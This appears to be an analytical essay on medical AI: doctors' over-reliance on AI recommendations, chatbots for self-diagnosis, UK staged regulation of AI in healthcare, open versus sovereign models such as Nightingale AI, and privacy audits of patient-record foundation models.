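In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe two drugs for 16 patients on a screen. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation of which facts about the patient had influenced it most. The AI's suggestions clearly changed the doses the doctors prescribed. Adding an explanation made no further difference, and the doctors who called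 the explanations useful were not the ones whose prescriptions the explanations had changed.

The second study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), put 19 doctors in a mock intensive-care room and recorded where they looked. Each prescribed a dose, saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe, and could then change the prescription. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed the problem, but they paid no more attention to the explanations than when the advice was safe. With 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the two results count against the popular idea that an AI system is safe if it gives doctors explanations for its recommendations.

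Chatbots may be harder to resist, because they give their reasons in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in large language model assisted diagnostic reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received training in AI. Each doctor worked through six vignettes with answers from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored an average of 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. This is more direct evidence of over-reliance than the GPT-4 scores in the Boston paper, because the researchers controlled when the advice was wrong. The trial did not measure how often real advice is wrong, which is probably much less than half the time.

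The timing of the advice also affects how much doctors rely on it. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial, told Mundell that doctors start committing to a diagnosis as soon as they talk to the patient, so later advice has little influence. He proposes giving the advice before the consultation, which would increase the influence of both good and bad advice. Asking for the doctor's opinion first, as in the eye-tracking study, protects independent judgement but loses some of the benefit of early advice.

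In April 2026, Faisal's answer to over-reliance was "open, inspectable models with proper monitoring". Monitoring could reveal that a model keeps making the same mistake, and openness would help researchers find out why. Neither would do much to help a doctor faced with a plausible wrong answer, and Faisal's studies give little reason to think that an explanation would.

### "Don't"

Faisal told the Science Media Centre that people should not diagnose themselves with a chatbot. He said that a consumer chatbot is not a medical device, has no regulatory status and has "no liability when it's wrong". He suggested using chatbots to prepare better questions for a doctor.

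He is broadly right about device law. In the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the rules even if people ask it for medical advice. A company that sold the same model as a symptom checker would have to follow them. But device regulation provides less assurance than Faisal's contrast implies, because makers of the lowest-risk devices, Class I, can declare their own compliance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products reach the market this way, and that as a result nobody knows much about their risks and benefits.

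"No liability" is too strong, and it would be more accurate to warn that compensation would be slow, expensive and uncertain. An injured person could sue a chatbot's developer for negligence, and UK consumer law does not let a company's terms exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It is less clear whether the stricter rules on defective products, which need no proof of negligence, cover software that people use online. A new EU directive applies such rules to this software for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it does not bind Great Britain. A claimant would also have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the harm, even though the company had warned users to see a doctor.

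This uncertainty remains when a patient sees a doctor who uses AI. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions, notes that responsibility may involve professionals, institutions, developers and insurers. But a patient with a claim against a hospital can at least identify an organisation that owed them care.

The best evidence on Faisal's advice is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a scenario about someone falling ill, and had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use, such as an internet search.

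When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better on either measure than people without the models. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right one of the model's several suggestions.

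The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which date from spring 2024 and are now far behind the best models. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms could do much better, but it would take another trial with ordinary users to show this. The result also supports a milder message than "Don't", since participants with chatbots were about as good at choosing what to do as those who looked things up in their usual way. Joseph Alderman gave such a message in the same set of comments, saying that chatbots could help people understand their conditions but that people should check important decisions with a professional. The trial did not test Faisal's suggestion of preparing questions for the doctor.

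### Like a drug, or like a doctor

Faisal has proposed two models for regulating medical AI. One is to assess it "like humans, not a screwdriver". The other is to release it in stages, as with a new drug.

A new drug is tested on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands more in randomised trials. The regulator keeps collecting reports of side effects after licensing it. The equivalent for AI would be to run a system silently on current patients, let it advise doctors in a few hospitals, compare patients treated with and without it, and only then sell it widely. The team behind the AI Clinician planned its hospital studies in roughly this order.

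The analogy with drugs is weakest on updates. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a language model within months, and a trial of the old version provides only limited evidence about the new one. Regulators can freeze the software, as with DERM, or approve a plan in advance that sets out which changes the developer may make and how it will test them. An AI's effect also depends on how people use it, as the Welsh trial of PRISM showed, so a good result in one hospital may not carry over to the next. Staged release also requires someone to control the release, but doctors and patients already have general chatbots on their phones.

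Faisal uses a screwdriver as his example of a tool that has one purpose and works the same way every time. A language model accepts any question, so its maker cannot test every use. Nobody can test a doctor on every case either, so we rely on exams, years of supervised work, limits on what each specialist may do, and the power to take away a licence. Under the same approach, every AI system would start with low-risk work under supervision and get more freedom as its record improves.

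Exams work for doctors partly because anyone who passes also has abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks terrified. A model that scores highly on vignettes may lack these abilities. A model's blind spot also causes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, rather than only among one doctor's patients. Regulators can't discipline a model, so a company or a hospital has to answer for it. But AI should face more demanding tests than doctors in one respect, because models can be tested in ways that doctors can't. A regulator can run a model on 10,000 past cases overnight, then repeat the test with each patient's age or ethnicity changed.

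### Learner plates for AI

The UK now plans to adopt something close to both models. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Faisal is not among the members listed in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The comparison here is based on the two sets of proposals, not on anything he has said about the Commission.

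The Commission reported on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main proposal, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would give it fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring while a product is in use, a public database of safety information, and stronger enforcement powers, which HTN says would include fines.

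The L-plate is closer to Faisal's comparison with humans than to the one with drugs. In June 2026, HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* quoted minutes in which the commissioners said the deployment of AI should "mirror that of human professional style progression". They were discussing agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and wanted these systems to show competence before taking on riskier work.

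Drug regulation is stricter than supervised release. A company normally cannot sell a new drug until trials have shown that it works, whereas an AI model with L-plates would be used to treat ordinary patients under supervision while evidence was still being collected. Supervised use could still supply the prospective trials that Faisal asks for, if some hospitals or patients went without the model for comparison. If everyone got it at once, the MHRA might learn that it was safe enough but not whether it improved patients' health. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March record members' view that early access should not excuse manufacturers from showing that their systems improve patient outcomes.

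NICE's three-year permission for DERM is already a kind of L-plate, and it shows how hard the monitoring will be. If the software wrongly flags a harmless mole, a dermatologist finds out within weeks, but if it wrongly sends someone home, nobody finds out until the patient comes back, perhaps a year later and to a different hospital. The more freedom an autonomous system has, the fewer of its mistakes a hospital will see, unless someone traces the discharged patients through cancer records or keeps checking a sample of them. L-plates also depend on a supervising doctor, and the studies of doctors who received bad advice suggest that this doctor will not always intervene.

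The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that confusion about liability was holding back adoption. HTN reports that the Commission went on to recommend contracts that divide responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals, and work across the UK's health services to make sure that patients who receive poor care can get redress. It also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which could bring some consumer chatbots under the rules, depending on how the government writes it.

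On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law, and the response sets out priorities and first steps. The MHRA has begun one of these steps by opening applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This phase will deal with monitoring products after their release.

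## Open models, European data and patient privacy

Faisal wants the UK and Europe to train medical AI on their own patients' data and open the models to inspection. He told the Science Media Centre in April 2026 that good results on cases from Boston are weak evidence of how well a model will work for a patient in London. He added that the leading commercial models are closed and American, and "we cannot fully audit what we cannot see inside". He therefore argued that the UK and Europe need "sovereign, open health foundation models", meaning general models of patient data, like Nightingale AI, that they control.

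Local validation could address the point about Boston, even for a closed model. If an American system did well in a prospective trial in British hospitals, its origin would no longer be a reason to doubt its accuracy.

Local training data should still help, because it reflects local patients, drugs and record-keeping, but how much it helps varies. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) describes HealthFormer, which predicts people's later measurements from earlier ones. It did about as well on volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, as on the group that supplied its training data, at least for the kinds of measurement available for both. That is an easier test than moving a model between two emergency departments, since UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average and research staff measured them in a standard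 way.

Faisal's point about auditing is partly right. Anyone who can use a closed model can test its behaviour on thousands of cases, as the Boston team did with o1, but they can't check its training data. A regulator could demand confidential access to that data, as drug regulators do with manufacturing secrets. The EU's AI Act will let authorities inspect the training data of high-risk systems once those rules take effect, but independent researchers would still have no access.

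When a model's parameters are open, a hospital can run it on its own computers, so that patient records stay in the building, and can keep the same version for years. Researchers can also repeat each other's tests. But a doctor could not learn from the parameters why the model gave a particular answer, because they are millions or billions of numbers.

A model's country of origin does not determine whether it is open. Meta, an American company, released the parameters of Llama 3, one of the models in the Oxford trial of chatbots, while IDM, which is developing a "sovereign" medical AI in Germany, publishes only components of its software. The best argument for a European model is about control. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London, worries that the NHS increasingly relies on foreign technology over which UK law has limited reach. A successful trial would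 not remove that worry, because a foreign supplier could still change its product, raise the price or withdraw it.

### AMIE and MIRA

In June 2026, Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, made a separate argument for openness in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. Nature had just published papers on AMIE and MIRA, two systems that manage a patient's care as well as suggesting a diagnosis. Google's AMIE talks to patients by text over several visits. In a blinded, randomised comparison with actors as patients, it did as well as a panel of primary care doctors. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can interview a simulated patient, order tests and prescribe drugs. On hundreds of cases from real emergency records, it matched or beat doctors for many conditions.

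Valencia said that MIRA is open-source but AMIE is not, so AMIE cannot be evaluated independently and is "not something we can ultimately rely on". By open-source he meant that other people can use the system, which is a weaker requirement than Faisal's. It would not rule out o1, because outside researchers can and do test that model even though its parameters are secret.

Other researchers' comments on MIRA show why it helps to be able to rerun a system. Wei Xing noted that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which might explain its higher accuracy. Another team could now limit the number of tests and see whether the advantage disappears. However, Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield warned that the language model inside MIRA may have read papers based on the same database as its test cases, and nobody can check that without the language model's training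 data.

Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, released medical language models with open parameters, code and training data. According to EPFL (2026), the Swiss university behind the project, each model outperformed the general model it was built on, and the best gained 6.6 percentage points on medical exams. But the team could publish the training data only because they were not confidential patient records, so a model trained on NHS records can't be open in this way.

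### What Nightingale AI is

Faisal launched Nightingale AI in March 2025. According to Raileanu's *Launching 'Nightingale AI'*, he said it would learn "exclusively" from healthcare data and that no other health system had data on the NHS's scale in such an advanced digital state. It is meant to read medical records, laboratory results, scans, genetic data and published research.

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest description of how such a model makes predictions. Faisal and Nightingale's co-lead, Marek Rei, wrote the paper with three others. The team turned each patient's record into a sequence of tokens, short codes for events such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a blood result or the passing of time. The model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next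 word. To estimate a patient's risk, the team gives the model the record so far and has it generate 20 possible futures. If the patient dies in three of them, the estimated risk of death is 15 per cent.

The usual way to train these models is to join all the records end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length. Patients with long records then dominate the training, and the model may use one patient's history to predict another's future. Placidi and colleagues kept patients separate and gave more weight to those with shorter records. They tested this on four tasks with Boston records, such as predicting death in hospital. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 9.3 per cent. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose by only 0.6 per cent.

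They also found that the version best at predicting the next token was not the best at these clinical tasks. A project that adds data and computing power may therefore get better at predicting records without getting better at predicting what doctors need to know.

Faisal also wants Nightingale to predict images and heart traces. He told Mundell that if a doctor asked about an antibiotic for a chest infection, Nightingale should be able to show what the patient's X-ray would look like after the course. Predicting the effect of a treatment is harder than predicting what usually comes next because, as with the AI Clinician, the records mix the effects of treatment with those of illness. Adding more records of the same kind will not separate them.

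The British government has given the project one million hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Silverman, in *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data*, compares this to the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. That is a lot for a university project, but the leading commercial models now take hundreds of times as much as GPT-3 did. If Nightingale used 5,000 chips at once, the number Faisal gave Schenker, the million hours would last a little over eight days.

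### Ownership and progress

Nightingale is a non-profit project. Its funders include UKRI's AI Hub in Generative Models and the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Faisal told Schenker that its business model is like that of Linux, the free operating system, and that companies can build on Nightingale and contribute to it but can't own it or access the data.

Bupa, an international health insurer, sponsors Nightingale AI, according to The Innovator's *How Nightingale AI Could Help Usher In Personalized Medicine*. The article also mentions planned sponsorships with drug and device companies that "will benefit its partners", but gives no details. Those details matter because an insurer could profit from a model that forecasts people's health, even without seeing any patient records.

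Accounts of the training data differ. Faisal told Schenker around September 2025 that the project involved millions of anonymised records, with millions more to come from a Californian children's hospital group. The Innovator reports that the project is starting with 60,000 already public records and aims to cover half a billion patients by 2030. In the same article, Faisal predicts that the project will add two years to life expectancy and cut preventable deaths by 20 per cent, but the article gives no calculation for either figure.

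By early December 2026 the project appears to have released neither a Nightingale model nor any test results for one. The closest work is in two papers that Faisal's group published in October and November. Their models have about 50 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and were trained on American and South Korean research databases. They handle coded events but not scans, and used no records from the NHS or the EU. The papers are useful groundwork, but still far from covering half a billion patients.

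### The literature student

Faisal told Mundell in April 2026 that ChatGPT answers medical questions much like "a literature student" who has read a medical textbook and knows English but lacks a doctor's intuition. But he also told the Science Media Centre that month that each generation of leading models outperforms the last.

The comparison was already out of date for written cases when he made it. A general model had beaten two specialists at triage using ordinary emergency notes, which few literature students could do. Xing noted in the Science Media Centre comments that general models with no clinical training scored about as well as AMIE on one benchmark. A specialised medical model's 6.6-point lead on an exam could disappear when the next general model comes out, unless the developers start again from the newer model.

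The comparison is fairer for data other than text. Faisal said the question now is whether AI can reason about "a patient and their multimodal data", which includes scans and heart traces. A model trained on such data could learn patterns that no textbook describes. Mundell cites another Imperial team, which used millions of heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) and found that AI could help predict diabetes and kidney disease from them. That supports training on patient data, but the recordings came from Brazil and the United States, so the finding does not show that the data have to be European. A direct test would give Nightingale and the newest general model the same records, scans and heart traces from British patients.

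### How a model can leak records

A model that continues patients' records might reproduce a real record from its training data. Suppose someone knows that a politician had a hip replacement and, two years later, a broken wrist. They could enter those events and see whether the model adds a psychiatric diagnosis. Removing names from the training data gives only limited protection, because the sequence of events may be unique to one person.

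*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi et al., 2026), which Faisal co-wrote, tests for such leaks. The team trained a model on the records of 228,508 Boston patients and compared its answers about them with its answers about patients outside the training data. This was necessary because a good model will guess many events correctly from general patterns. When continuing long records, the model was at most 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients. For patients with depression, the team also gave it just enough of the start of each record to be unique to that patient. It produced the diagnosis in 16.4 per cent of attempts for training patients and 16.8 per cent for the others.

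In a more sensitive test, the team added an A or a B at random to the end of each record and trained a second model on the labelled records. Medical knowledge doesn't help in guessing a random label, so any success beyond chance must come from memory. Given one training patient with each label, the model could tell which was which about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model that the team deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients got nearly every label right.

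Stibbe and colleagues concluded that the full model had memorised a little but that their attacks did not reliably expose individual patients. This is reassuring about a small model trained on coded events, but larger models generally memorise more, and doctors' written notes contain more identifying details. An average can also hide a few patients whose records do leak.

The risk of leaks makes it hard for Nightingale to be open. Faisal promises "open, inspectable models", but he has also said that users will not be able to download Nightingale AI. The restriction is sensible, because once the parameters are public, nobody can recall them and anyone can attack them for as long as they like. But it weakens the comparison with Linux, which anyone can download and change. If outsiders can only send the model questions, they can inspect it little better than they can a closed commercial model.

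One compromise would be to let approved researchers examine the parameters and training records inside a secure data environment. They could then do a proper audit, including the random-label test, which requires training a second model on the records. But regulators could ask an American company for the same access, so this would not by itself be a reason to prefer a European model.

Nightingale also plans to use federated learning. Each hospital or country trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A central computer combines the changes, sends out the improved model, and repeats the process. The records never move, so there is no central store to steal. But the parameters may still contain information the model has memorised. The Innovator reports that a data protection officer has to check by hand that nobody could reconstruct personal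 information from the results, and that Faisal's team is trying to automate this check. Until the team succeeds, training across many countries is likely to be slow.

### Foresight and the people who object

Faisal has argued that sick patients share their data willingly and that the people who object are healthy. Sick people have more to gain from research, but some of them object too. Just Treatment's *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026) describes a campaign by patients against sharing their records with an American company's software. Willingness evidently depends on who will get the data as well as on a person's health. Sick people also have more to lose from a leak, since their records are longer, more distinctive and more likely to contain something they want to keep private.

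Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has raised an objection that applies however willing patients are, in commenting on Foresight, a British model that predicts the next event in a patient's record. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) describes a pilot that trains Foresight on the records of 57 million people in England, with names and other personal details removed. The data run from November 2018 to the end of 2023 and include hospital admissions and COVID-19 vaccinations, but not doctors' notes or test results. The model and the data stay inside NHS England's secure data environment, and researchers may use them only for work related to COVID-19.

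Rocher called privacy in such models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* (May 2025). The detail that makes the data useful also makes them hard to anonymise. Rocher wanted the models to stay under strict NHS control, which is compatible with Faisal's call for sovereign models but not with publishing the models' parameters. The results from Stibbe and colleagues are some evidence that the privacy risk is manageable, but Foresight's data cover about 250 times as many patients, and the same result may not hold for it.

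Despite Foresight's strict controls, NHS England paused it in June 2025 after GPs' representatives complained that they had not known researchers were using GP records, collected for COVID-19 research, to train an AI. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, also argues that the project claimed success although its preprint contains no evidence of it. The GPs' complaint had little to do with whether patients were sick or healthy. A secure data environment can control who sees the records, but people also want a say in what researchers use them for.

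### The European Health Data Space

Faisal's plan for half a billion patients depends on the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on the use and exchange of health records. He told Schenker that the medical data of "every patient in Europe" must be available for reuse by 2030. According to The Innovator, the law takes effect in March 2029.

The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing data for research apply from March 2029, so both dates are roughly right. The rules for genetic data, which Nightingale is meant to process, apply only from March 2031. The EU has about 450 million people. Faisal's figure of half a billion includes the UK, which the regulation does not cover.

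"Every patient" is also too strong. People in the EU will be able to opt out of having their data reused, at any time and without giving a reason, although countries may override this for some public purposes. If Faisal is right that healthy people are the ones who object, they will opt out more often and the model will learn mostly from the sick. Health records already overrepresent the sick. In the Science Media Centre comments on Foresight, Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool said that the NHS rarely collects data on healthy people, which makes its records a poor basis for learning how to prevent disease.

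Developers will need a permit for a stated purpose, which can include training AI, and will have to work with the records in a secure environment rather than receive copies. According to Lifebit, which sells software for this kind of work, users will see records with codes in place of names, and the raw data will not leave the environment. The regulation lets users take out only non-personal data. European data protection authorities have said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous, so Nightingale's developers may have to show that nobody could extract patients' details from the model's parameters before taking it out.
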